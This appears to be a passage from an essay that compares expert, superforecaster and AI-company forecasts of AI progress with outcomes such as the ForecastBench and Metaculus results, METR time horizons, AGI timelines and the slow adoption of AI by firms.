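The institute's expert panel seems to have made the same kind of mistake more recently. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard programming problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader's comment points out that the set had only 15 problems. Four earlier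 models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2's five added only two to the total. The forecast was still too low, but two more problems out of 15 are weak evidence of a sudden jump in ability.

### Forecasting the forecasters

AI's progress at forecasting gives a cleaner comparison, because people on both sides made predictions in advance. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recount a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver guessed that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it within one or two years. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolate trends had long predicted 2026 or 2027.

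The second group now looks close to right. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. In early September, two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdraws his judgment of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. (He works with a company that sells AI forecasts.)

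Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* says that AI models haven't equalled the company's forecasters in work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It prefers contests that keep testing new human forecasts, such as those on Metaculus, where it says professionals have won every quarter by a large margin.

The latest Metaculus results no longer fit that description. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the score of a team of the ten best AI forecasters against a team of human professionals, where zero means a tie.

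| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant, although that doesn't prove the two teams were equally good. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

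The table also shows that extrapolation can mislead if it uses the wrong measurements. Anyone who drew a line through the first four scores would have concluded that AI was falling further behind. The forecast for 2026 or 2027 succeeded because it followed a different series. Choosing which measurements to extrapolate is a smaller version of the reference class problem.

### Straight lines that experts expect to bend

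METR's *time horizon* is the length of the longest software tasks an AI can complete reliably, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the horizon at 80% success, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

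The panel also estimated when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. These dates fit poorly with the forecasts for 2026. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months, but reaching eight hours in 2030 implies that the doubling time then slows to roughly three years. For superforecasters, it slows to about 15 months. If the horizon instead kept doubling every seven months from the Mythos result, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

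The two medians may come from different people, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Experts may also have good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips. But the pattern looks a lot like the one in the earlier contests, where people expected the trend to continue in the near future and then slow.

An eight-hour horizon would be weaker evidence of AI's independence than it appears. METR's tasks are software tasks with checkable results, and Naam put the reliable horizon of OpenAI's agents on real tasks at about 16 minutes. The Epoch index has a similar weakness because it is built from test scores. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that both measures have flaws. They also distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful across the economy. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate without faster progress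 in broad ones, and software trends would then look spectacular while most other work changed slowly.

The panel leans towards expecting ordinary technological change in the longer term, but not confidently. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. To count as AGI, an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

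On average, the experts also gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. These are nearly the same reference classes that Hanson, Yudkowsky and others argued about, and the experts did not settle on one. Over nine months, their average rating of AI's impact rose only slightly, while the superforecasters' rating moved about twice as far.

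One of the panel's forecasts may already look too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, one of which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI system that constructed a proof about a version of those equations. If mathematicians accept the proof and judge that it bears on the prize problem, an event that the median expert gave a 40% chance of not happening by 2040 will have happened within about a year of the forecast.

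People at AI companies expect far more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, experts put the chance that the growth rate of effective computing would triple by 2029 at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 8%. These forecasts concern different events, so both could prove accurate, but a successor built by AI without any such acceleration would surprise most people who fear an intelligence explosion.

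### Better models, slower customers

Sceptics have predicted the use of AI more accurately than its abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay behind the "normal technology" view, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

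This fits the network view, because a firm has to change how it works before a better model makes much difference to it. But most of those three years passed before AI agents could do long tasks, so the survey is weak evidence of how firms will respond to the agents of 2026. Meanwhile, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Customers can be buying a lot of AI even if it hasn't yet measurably raised their productivity.

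Growth also depends on people who have no interest in buying AI. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, it led them to cancel projects worth $85 billion. If an AI needs more chips to improve, its progress depends on developers overcoming this opposition.

Falling prices could speed up adoption even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They expect work that today's AIs can do to become a commodity, much as machine-made goods did. But they add that some tasks will still need people, which would slow down the rest of the work. They also note that competitors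 in fields such as cyber-defence may keep paying for the largest models.
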